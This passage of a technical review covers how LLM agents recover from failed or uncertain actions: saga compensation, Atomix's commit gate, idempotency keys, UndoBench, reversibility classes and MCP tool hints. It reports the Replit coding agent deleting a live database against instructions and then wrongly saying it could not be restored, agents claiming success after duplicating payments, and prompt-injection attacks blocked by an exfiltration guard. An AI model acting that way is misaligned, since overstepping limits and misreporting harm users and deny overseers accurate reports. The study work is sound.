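An agent can avoid some compensations by delaying the steps that would need them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and handles each effect according to whether it can be undone. Reversible effects, such as a refundable booking, take place immediately, and the software compensates for them if the transaction aborts. Changes to local files wait in a staging area. Irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, wait at a gate until the transaction commits.

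Suppose the buyer's $5,000 deposit is nonrefundable. Even if the agent asks to pay it first, Atomix holds the payment and lets the freight and storage bookings go ahead. When storage turns out to be full, Atomix cancels the freight for a $300 fee and discards the unsent payment. Zhang and colleagues recommend this order, with the irreversible payment last. The agent does not have to work it out, because a developer has declared each tool's class in an adapter, a wrapper of about 17 lines of code.

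Atomix also controls when agents that share a resource may commit. Each transaction T gets a number e(T) that fixes its place in the order. Each resource r has a frontier, a number that the program running the agents raises once all earlier work on that resource has finished. T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

If transaction 7 is changing the address on an order and transaction 8 is supposed to cancel that order, transaction 8 has to wait for 7 to finish. If 7 has changed data that 8 had already read, Atomix aborts 8 and retries it with fresh data. This works for agents under one program's control, but a supplier's stock also changes when other customers buy, and the buyer's software cannot certify that those customers' transactions have finished.

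Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated shop tasks per setting, using GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leftovers or duplicates. A separate test made 500 attempts to send an email that should never go out, because its transaction was going to abort.

| | Clean success, 10% of calls fail | Clean success, 30% fail | Clean success, failures in bursts | Wrong emails sent, of 500 |
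|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 67% | 0 |
| Restore the agent's state and replay | 63% | 53% | 57% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 60% | 0 |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 43% | 400 |
| No recovery | 27% | 0% | 60% | 500 |

The email result is the most convincing because a gate can stop an email that a saga could not unsend. All the methods delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so the gate was not simply blocking everything. Try-confirm-cancel did as well as Atomix here but needed about 50 lines of code per tool.

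The evidence on recovery is weaker. Atomix and the replay method were statistically tied, and remained so when Mohammadi and colleagues extended the comparison to 114 runs at a 10% failure rate. Atomix scored only 60% on ten tasks with no failures, so differences of about ten points may be noise. When failures came in bursts, at an average rate of about 12%, agents with no recovery did nearly as well as Atomix and better than the saga. Atomix gained most when a call had taken effect but the reply never arrived. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the competing methods themselves and did not test a production saga engine, so a mature product might perform differently from their saga.

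The gate has limits in dealings between firms. While an effect waits, the agent receives a placeholder reply that the call is queued. This is enough for a confirmation email, but a supplier cannot answer an offer it has not received. If the freight company needs the supplier's order number, and the supplier issues that number only after it has the deposit, the agent cannot hold back the deposit and still book the freight.

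A transaction with two gated effects has the same problem as a saga with two pivots. Atomix releases the effects one after the other, so if the second keeps failing, the first has already gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues say that software above the tools cannot prevent this, because prevention would require a commit protocol in the tools themselves. Atomix records what went out and what failed, and reports both to the operator along with any cancellation fees. The operator still bears those losses unless the other side has posted a bond, money locked in advance that its owner forfeits by failing to meet an obligation.

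The gate also depends on the developer's labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out.

### Proving that the steps run in order

Khan models sagas in a runtime that waits for each external call to finish before starting the next. If the transaction aborts, the runtime compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. He used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that the calls can never finish out of order. If an agent asked a bank to raise a card limit and then charged the card without waiting, the bank might process the charge first and decline it.

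Khan acknowledges that this result is true almost by definition, since calls that never overlap cannot overtake each other. He therefore adds a second proof for calls that run at the same time, where each effect is released only when it and all earlier effects are complete. If three calls finish after 5, 2 and 8 seconds, their effects are released at 5, 5 and 8 seconds. This requires the runtime to hold back an effect after its call has finished, which it cannot do if the hotel books the room as soon as it receives the request.

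Khan assumes in the proofs that the language model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Models in use often give different answers to the same prompt, although some workflow software works around this by recording each answer and replaying it after a crash. Khan designed but did not build the handling of repeated requests, timeouts and partial failures for real tools, so the proofs do not guarantee that a hotel will accept a cancellation. In a test with artificial schedules, calls finished out of order in all 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in none with it, but Khan did not run this part of the system with live agents.

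### Returning to a saved state

Sometimes a workflow can restore a snapshot instead of compensating for its actions. A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and restoring it replaces the current state with the copy. This needs no inverse for each action, but it needs control of the whole system.

STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, uses agents to find, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software research, reports that STRATUS enforces a rule called transactional no-regression. Under this rule, a failed repair can be rolled back to a safe state, so an attempted repair should leave the service no worse than before. An undo agent keeps the executed actions on a stack and reverses the latest first. Because the changes are already live by then, this is strictly speaking compensation, but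 the goal is to restore a known earlier state. The review reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The rule suits an operator that owns the machines. If a repair involves ordering a replacement disk from a vendor, the operator's software can restore its own settings but not the vendor's stock.

An incident at Replit, whose coding agent builds software from a user's instructions, shows why snapshots are useful. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's restore feature did recover it.

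A compensating action alone could not have repaired the damage. Undoing a deletion means recreating the record, which requires a saved copy of its contents. Restoring a snapshot recovers the deleted records, but it also removes every legitimate change made since the snapshot was taken, much as the badly written stock compensation erased another customer's purchase. It also affects only the database. If an agent had emailed customers or charged their cards, the emails and charges would remain, and an agent working from the restored records might charge the cards again. The replay method in the Atomix tests had a similar fault, and repeated calls led it to send 200 of the 500 wrong emails.

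For the same reasons, a buyer cannot expect a supplier to restore last night's database backup when one order falls through, because the supplier would lose every order other customers had placed since then. Undoing a single deal between firms therefore almost always requires a compensating transaction.

The Replit case also raises a concern about letting a model decide whether an action can be undone. The agent was wrong about its own system, whose restore feature worked. An agent using an unfamiliar firm's tools would usually know less about them. If RAC's language model similarly missed a compensation that existed, RAC would treat the action as harmless and leave it in place.

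### How the systems compare

| | Who writes the compensation | What triggers it | Effects that cannot be compensated | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, with checks by validation agents | A failed step or a failed check | No special rule | Scheduling problems |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or a language model | A failed call, after retries and alternatives | Treated as harmless | Simulated tools |
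| Atomix | The developer, in each tool's adapter | A failed call, outdated data or a veto before commit | Held until commit | Simulated and self-hosted services |
| STRATUS | An undo agent | A failed repair | Outside the reach of a return to a safe state | Two cloud-repair benchmarks |
| Khan's runtime | Assumed to exist | An abort | Not covered | Proofs and artificial schedules |

None of these evaluations sent a compensation to an independent business, such as a hotel that could decline a refund or stop responding. The Atomix tests were the most realistic, with working websites and a real mail server, but Mohammadi and colleagues ran these on their own machine. In the RAC tests, the developers wrote many of the tools themselves, including those that cancelled bookings.

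Logging calls outside the model and holding back irreversible effects happen on the agent owner's side, so they should work much the same when the counterparty is a stranger. But compensation also needs the counterparty to cooperate, and these experiments provide very little evidence about that cooperation.

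## What happens when an agent does not know whether its action took effect?

Before an agent can compensate for a step, it has to know whether the step took effect. Suppose the buyer's agent tells a card processor to pay the supplier's $5,000 deposit. The processor takes the payment, but the connection drops and its confirmation never arrives, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. The agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the processor or was still in a queue and about to go through.

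The agent's log has an entry for the start of the payment but none for the end, so it doesn't show whether the payment went through. The agent could pay again, give up, or cancel the order, and any of these may be a mistake.

| What happened | If the agent pays again | If it gives up | If it cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | The buyer pays once, as intended | The supplier has no deposit and may drop the order | The buyer loses a deal that a second attempt would have saved |
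| The payment went through | The buyer pays $10,000 | The buyer has paid for an order that its agent has abandoned | The buyer pays a $500 fee to leave a deal that was going well |
| The request is still in a queue | The buyer pays $10,000 | The payment goes through after the agent has moved on | The supplier finds no deposit to refund, and then the payment goes through |

Temporal's rule that a compensation must be harmless when its step never happened does not cover the last case, where the cancellation arrives before the payment. The cancellation harmlessly refunds nothing, and the payment then goes through.

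### Keys and status queries

An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a payment when it does not know whether the first attempt succeeded. The processor stores the key with the payment's result and returns that result if the same key arrives again, so the agent can repeat the request until it gets an answer. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes the rules of the payment company Stripe, which also rejects a repeated key if the payment details have changed. If a processor discards its keys after a day, a later retry can charge the card again.

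The agent can also query the payment's status, for example by listing recent charges, and pay again only if the deposit is missing.

Both methods depend on the receiver. A service that ignores keys will carry out a retried request twice, and an agent cannot query a service that offers no list. Li also proves that status queries alone cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose the agent checks for ten minutes and then pays again if no payment has appeared. This is correct if the first request was lost. But if the first request spends eleven minutes in a queue, the checks give the same answer as if it had been lost, so the agent pays again and both payments go through.

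More generally, let λ be the delay before a committed payment shows up in a query. Suppose an agent always gets the deposit paid within a time T when its first request is lost. If the first request is instead delayed and takes longer than T + λ to commit, the agent will pay twice. The agent can avoid this only if the processor guarantees that every request settles within some time Δ. It can then wait Δ + λ after its first request and check once. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

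Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in almost 26,000 runs on simulated services, and told the agents to do everything exactly once. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Some agents waited for the published display delay before checking, but they counted the delay from the timeout, and the request committed after the timeout. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying produced a duplicate.

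A status query that misses queued requests can lead agents to duplicate more actions than if they had no query at all. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected actions when they could look up the status, but only 13% when they could not. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer in this simulation.

Keys worked much better. When Li let every action accept a key, the agents used one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. Li also compared keys with waiting, with queue delays from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average, while keys gave the right result in 92% and took less than a minute. These figures describe what happens after a fault and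 don't measure how often real services leave requests in a queue after a timeout.

Agents were also poor at reporting duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Some developers put the checking into software around the agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the action took effect when the reply is unclear. If it did, the wrapper ends the attempt. If it did not, the wrapper allows a retry with the same key, and if the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. They report fewer duplicates, but they tested one model on two simulated tasks. Li tried a similar wrapper without keys, and it hardly changed the results of the strongest models, which already checked on their own.

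### UndoBench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a benchmark released in October, tried to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover when something goes wrong. They ran every task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. The main study used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or copying files between storage services, with two models, two agent toolkits, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions:

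12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 pairs of runs.

The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. If an agent fails a task without a fault, its failure with the fault is little evidence of how well it recovers, so Sah and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate from the 2,406 pairs whose normal run succeeded. The agents recovered in 1,124 of these, or 46.72%.

| Recovery method | Recovered, among competent pairs | Duplicate effects, among all pairs |
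|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal, then retry | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Keys had a limited effect because only three of the twelve services removed duplicates by key. On the two of those that handled payments, keys raised recovery from 40% and 65% to 100%. Another three services were safe for other reasons, such as a database that rejected repeated changes to its structure. The other six had no protection, and on five of them retrying produced a duplicate every time. With so few tasks, the overall advantage of keys could be anywhere from nothing to about 24 percentage points.

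The 53.33% probably measures the retry rule more than the models' judgement, since the method repeats a failed call whatever the error. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in both studies, produced duplicates in 66% of its naive-retry runs in UndoBench. In Li's tests, where it could choose what to do, it duplicated 14% of actions when an immediate check could have shown whether the first attempt had worked. Li also found that adding automatic retries cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. This is a reason for firms that use agents to turn off automatic retries on any payment without a key.

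Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.20% of the normal runs but recovered in only 21.48% of competent pairs with naive retry and 33.20% with keys, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. When Sah and colleagues changed the simulation so that all twelve services removed duplicates by key, recovery rose to 97.24% with no duplicates. This is the benchmark's most useful result because only the services changed. Most of the 21 remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool.

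They also varied the moment of the fault, using the commercial models and four tasks in which a change could stop halfway.

| Recovery rate | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has happened yet, retrying is safe whichever method the agent uses. A half-finished change is much harder to handle. Checking helped with only one of the four tasks, a switch to a new version of a cloud service, because the agent could see that the new version was already there and carry on. In another task, an interrupted operation had left behind a lock file that the agent could not remove. Keys helped with none of the tasks, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because none of the four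 services accepted keys.

UndoBench has other limits. Its main study used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are far weaker than the models firms would normally use. The services were simulated, each run had a single fault, and neither model ever completed one of the twelve tasks, even without a fault. In a supplementary test of checking before retrying, the agent recovered on seven tasks by stopping when it could not find out what had happened. Stopping was always right in that test because the action had always taken effect, but an agent facing a real timeout cannot assume that it has.

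The largest gap in UndoBench is that it does not measure how well agents undo their actions. It defines five points at which a fault can occur, including during a compensation, but Sah and colleagues measured only the three in the table and list the compensation case among those they did not study. According to the appendix, they also left out a saga method because their agents had no undo actions registered in advance.

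### Restarting from a saved state

Many agent toolkits save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the agent's own state, so that the agent can return to one after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't change other firms' records, so a buyer's agent that returns to one saved before it paid a deposit will try to pay the deposit again.

Keys are supposed to make repeating a request harmless, but they work only if the repeated request carries the same key. An ordinary program that restarts from the same state normally sends the same request. A language model writes the request again and may choose a new reference number or word the payment description differently, so the processor treats it as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint paid twice, and none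 of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten runs in one set-up are too few to give a reliable rate, but the cause is general, and they found reports of similar repeated actions across twelve agent toolkits.

Making the software produce the key solves only part of the problem. UndoBench's software calculates each key from the task, the tool and the exact inputs, so a repeated call gets the same key after a restart. But if the model changes one word of an input, the key changes too. The method can also block a repeat that the owner intended. If the owner wants two identical $50 gift cards, the second order has the same key as the first, and the shop will ignore it.

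Li suggests fixing one key for each intended action and replacing any new key the model supplies on a retry. That works well when the steps are planned in advance. But an agent that improvises may take different steps after the restore, so someone must decide whether a new request is an old one reworded. ACRFence would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the agent and have a second language model compare each new request with it. For a payment, if the amount and recipient match, the agent gets the recorded reply and no new payment goes out. If they differ, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

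*Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on what a restart should guarantee, describes a system called Crab that gives a restored agent stored replies for actions it has already completed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, requires that reopening a task not resend its requests. If a crash leaves an action without a confirmed result, the action stays marked as unknown. The software may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider supports this, but it may not assume that the action had no effect.

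### Choosing the next step from the evidence

Marking an action as unknown prevents a duplicate, but the rest of the work still has to continue or stop. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a controller that chooses between querying, sending a request, waiting, compensating and handing the task to a person. It works as follows:

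1. The controller lists every state of affairs that is consistent with what it has observed so far.
2. It rules out any action that would cause a new violation, such as a second payment, in even one of those states, however unlikely.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions, carries it out, and removes the states that the reply contradicts.
4. It declares the task complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and would still hold after any queued requests go through.

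In the deposit example, the controller starts with three possible states: the request was lost, the payment went through, or the request is in a queue. Suppose the processor's list of payments is always current, and the processor guarantees that it will settle requests within ten minutes. A query that finds no payment rules out the second state, but the agent still must not pay again, because the request may be in the queue. After ten minutes, another query that finds nothing leaves only the first state, so the agent may pay. Without the ten-minute guarantee, the controller could never rule out the third state, and a person would have to take over.

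Zhu and colleagues first tested the controller without a language model on 37 simulated cases, and it safely completed 28. Three simpler sets of rules, with the same list of states and safety check, also completed 28. The controller plans several steps ahead, which saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with one of the rule sets but took nearly 70 times as much computing time to choose actions. The safety check therefore seems more valuable than the planning.

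Two small language models then chose the actions in 29 of the cases. Both saw the evidence, and the safety check blocked any dangerous proposal. The models completed 9 of 58 runs without further help and 30 of 58 when they also saw the planner's recommended next action. With the recommendation, the number of blocked proposals fell from 317 to 123.

Even with the advice, the models did worse than the simple rules. The rules completed 28 of all 37 cases, so they must have completed at least 20 of these 29 (69%), while the models with advice completed 52%. The comparison is imperfect because the models could make only eight proposals per run. Zhu and colleagues also did not test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped the models as much as advice from the planner. Still, these results favour a fixed procedure over a small model's judgement for deciding whether to repeat a payment.

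A bigger obstacle to using the method between firms is that it needs a complete list of possible states. Zhu and colleagues gave the controller such a list, including how later attempts could turn out, but a freight company doesn't publish one. If the list leaves out what actually happened, the safety check no longer guarantees anything. Where the simulated provider offered no useful status query, none of the four methods could confirm completion, even in a case where the action had succeeded.

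### When the compensation fails

A compensation is a request to someone else's system, so its reply can get lost too. Suppose the storage booking has failed, the agent has cancelled the freight, and its request to cancel the supplier's order times out. The supplier may have refunded the $4,500 or may never have received the request. Zhu and colleagues count this as a new uncertainty to resolve, not a completed rollback.

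Whether an agent can safely repeat a compensation depends on how it is worded. Repeating "cancel order 1187" is safe because a second request has no effect on an order that is already cancelled. "Pay back $4,500" may produce two refunds if repeated, so it needs an idempotency key. The agent should store the key before sending the first request. If the request times out, the agent should record the outcome of the compensation as unknown and retry with the same key while the key is valid.

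Temporal's advice to continue with the remaining compensations does not always apply when an agent cannot tell whether an action took effect. Zhu and colleagues forbid undoing a step while something that depends on it still exists or could take effect later. If the freight cancellation times out, the agent should not cancel the supplier's order, because a truck may still be coming for the goods. It can continue with compensations that do not affect the freight.

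The agent also cannot wait indefinitely to find out about the truck, because the supplier may give refunds only until Friday. Someone has to set a time, well before that deadline, for passing the question to a person who can telephone the freight company. If a firm replies that it will not give a refund, retrying is pointless because the buyer has a dispute, not a missing message.

There is very little evidence on how well agents handle any of this. Two of the scenarios that Zhu and colleagues tested required compensation, and the simple rules completed all four cases in them. A third, called "ambiguous compensation", gave the controller nothing to compensate because the goal was already met at the start. In the scenario where an earlier removal might still be in progress, the language models completed one of four runs with advice and none without it.

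Zhu and colleagues recommend that the person who takes over after a failed rollback receive the exact requests with their identifiers, the effects known to have happened, the possibilities still open, the work still owed, the actions still permitted, and the time and money already spent. This information should come from the saga's log. The agent's own summary is not a safe substitute, because Li's agents often reported success after duplicating an action.

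## Can actions be sorted in advance by whether they can be undone?

The order of a saga's steps depends on which ones the agent can undo, so someone has to know this before the first step runs. In the buyer's saga, the agent has to know whether the supplier's deposit is refundable or is the pivot. Knowing this also helps the owner decide which steps need a person's approval.

Atomix and RAC get this knowledge from developers' labels or a language model's guess, and either can be wrong. One project from late 2026 sorts tools into classes in advance, and another looks for a way to undo each call just before the agent makes it.

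### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five Reversibility Classes and publishes a registry of tools with a class for each. The examples below come from the registry. Git is a program that keeps successive versions of a project's files.

| Class | Definition | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act |
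| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify the owner |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes that Git will include in the next version | Ask every time |
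| R4, irreversible | No later action can recall the effect or make up for it | Changing database rows without keeping the old values | Never act without explicit approval |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords and physical equipment. Sending content to outsiders is R4, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it.

R1 is the strictest promise. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

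1. There is a complete record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made beforehand.
2. The agent, or the person it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deal between firms normally fails the second and third requirements, because the buyer cannot write to the supplier's database, which holds the order, and the supplier has already received the order. The deal can therefore be R2 at best, and only if the supplier fixes the cancellation fee in advance. If someone at the supplier decides each refund individually, the deposit is R3.

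A class describes a call made in a particular setting, so one tool can have several classes. A call with more than one effect gets the class of its worst effect. Rules can assign a lower class to specific inputs, such as a request that only previews a file edit. A firm that uses the registry can also lower a class if it records a reason. For example, it can save a copy of a private file before each edit and treat the edit as R1. If the copy fails, the original class applies. No firm may lower the class of a disclosure.

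The classes only partly determine the order of a saga's steps. R1 and R2 steps are compensatable and can go first, but R4 steps can belong in different places. An emailed receipt is retriable and can follow the pivot, whereas a nonrefundable plane ticket is itself the pivot. Someone planning a saga would also need to label whether each step is retriable.

### How reliable are the labels?

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4, the worst class. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance.

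Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft label in 75 cases, was stricter in 67 and was more lenient in six. The match rate varied a great deal by class:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Matching ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Tools in the middle classes made up a far larger share of the sample than of the registry. If each class's match rate held for the whole registry, the ratings would agree on about 74% of tools. But the middle classes matter most for a saga, because they separate the steps it can undo easily from those it cannot. Some of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether a change is still restorable if a colleague might have noticed it.

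Neither 51% nor 74% measures accuracy, because nobody established the correct class for each tool. Sufi is also a co-author, and he rated 139 of the 148 tools by approving an AI's proposals in batches. At least one proposal wrongly rated a browser's search tool as harmless, missing an option that writes the results to a file. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software applies them as written.

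### Undoing one change can erase another

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo methods work, which is better evidence. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and a program tried to undo the agent's edit.

| Undo method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
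| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left both edits in place | Left both edits in place |
| Compare the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file | Removed only the agent's edit | Left both edits in place |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. Korth et al. would call the first method unsound, because the colleague's edit alone would have left the new text in the file.

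A similar problem arose in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the colleague had lost work. This outcome arguably even passes Korth and colleagues' test, since nobody could have added a row to a table that never existed.

In Git, the usual way to undo a commit is to step back by one. When a colleague had committed on top of the agent's work, this removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking that the latest commit was the agent's own prevented this mistake. Even with no colleague involved, undoing a commit while Git was partway through a merge lost the record that the merge was in progress. The R1 label for committing therefore holds only under certain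 conditions.

One method that worked well was for the agent to save the old value when it changed a database row, then restore that value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This preserved later changes to the same row and to other rows. The registry puts this tool in R4 because the tool does not save old values itself, so an agent that keeps them can make an "irreversible" change recoverable.

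These were small tests on local files and databases, with no two people editing at once. Waghmare and Sufi chose them to check particular labels, so the tests don't show how often undo fails in practice.

A further test shows why one label per tool may not be enough. The registry puts closing a browser tab in R3, and Sufi rated it R4. In the Chromium and Firefox set-ups tested, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from an ordinary text box, but in the Safari set-up it did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor and restored text that the page had saved during typing. The right class therefore depends on the browser and the page.

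### Asking for approval

By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software prompts a person before any call in R2, R3 or R4. To see how often this would happen, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing simulated office and customer-service tasks, and compared the software with a simpler rule that prompts a person before every call that changes something.

The software also includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the owner has approved the destination. These calls include fetching a web page, because the requested address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the website.

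Some runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of these to a particular action. The session guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, and the simpler rule before 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each.

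All 11 additional catches came from treating web fetches as a way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated them as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. A rule that treated web fetches the same way but lacked the five classes might do just as well. The replay also doesn't show how many attacks the guard would have prevented, since a person might have approved the action. The recorded tools were not in the registry, so Waghmare and Sufi had to classify 106 of them for the replay.

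The approval burden was similarly high for both rules. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that originally succeeded would have finished under the guard without an approval request. The pre-approved budget for R2 could reduce the burden. For example, the buyer could let its agent make any booking that it can cancel for a fee, as long as the fees total less than $800. The replay did not include such budgets.

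Reversibility is also only one reason to ask for an owner's approval. A thank-you email is R4, so an owner who relied on the classes alone would have to approve every one, while a refundable $50,000 order could be R2. Waghmare and Sufi say that the classes do not replace judgements of severity, limits on what an agent may do, or rules specific to a field.

### The Model Context Protocol's hints

Under the Model Context Protocol, the maker of a tool can attach four yes-or-no hints to it. If the maker leaves one out, the agent's software is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

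| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, and not only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these hints are most commonly used for confirmation prompts. An agent's software may run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running a destructive one.

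None of the four hints shows whether an action can be undone, so a refundable deposit and a nonrefundable one could have the same four values. Moving a file to the trash is destructive even though the owner can restore it, and sending an email only adds something even though nobody can unsend it. The hints also don't include the name of the cancellation tool, the fee, the deadline or who has the authority to cancel.

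To measure what this loses, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The result matched the registry for 363 of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of hints gives R2, so all 13 tools that the registry labels R2 were mismatches. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 had read-only hints. Neither set of labels has been verified, so a mismatch does not show which label is wrong.

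MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a proposal to add a reversibleHint for tools whose effects can be undone. The list of changes for the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) does not include this hint, and the charter of the protocol's group that studies the hints still lists the original four as the current set. The group is also considering whether a hint should be allowed to change between calls. For sagas, that could matter as much as a new hint, because a booking may be refundable until Friday and nonrefundable afterwards.

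Even a better hint could be false, because whoever runs a server can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires an agent's software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* documentation page adds that software should never decide whether to use a tool based on an untrusted server's hints. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use they would be if the software could not trust them.

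According to the blog, hints can still inform a decision, for example when one company runs both the agent and the server. But its contributors say a label that is useful only when true should be a contract, enforced by a system elsewhere in the software. Refundability is clearly such a label, because a supplier that marks a nonrefundable deposit as reversible is more likely to get the money without a person checking the terms. The blog notes that, in practice, most agent software trusts any server the user has chosen to install.

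### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that checks each call just before an agent makes it. POLAR refuses the call unless it can find a sequence of further calls that would undo it. It works in four steps:

1. In advance, a person called the curator records how each tool can be undone, at what loss and under what conditions, or that nothing can undo it.
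2. When the agent proposes a call that changes something, POLAR works out the current state from the database and the calls already made.
3. It searches the curator's entries for a way to undo the call. If the agent proposes several calls together, it looks for a sequence that undoes the last one first.
4. It scores the sequence and refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if there is no sequence.

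The score for each undo step depends on *w*, the curator's confidence in the entry:

- If another tool reverses the call exactly, the score is *w*.
- If the call can be undone only under some condition, the score is *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates for the call at a loss, the score is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
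- If the call uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

Suppose the curator assigns 0.95 confidence to both of the buyer's cancellations and records each fee as a share of the price. The $500 fee on the $5,000 deposit gives 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the deposit. The $300 fee on the $1,200 freight booking gives 0.95 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.71, so POLAR refuses the booking, although the possible loss is smaller. A curator could avoid this by scoring losses in dollars. But a sequence's score is that of its weakest step, so ten small losses would still count no more than one.

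Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used to test RAC, with six models and about 150 runs per setting. The table gives the average reward for airline and retail tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no check | Retail, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
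| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
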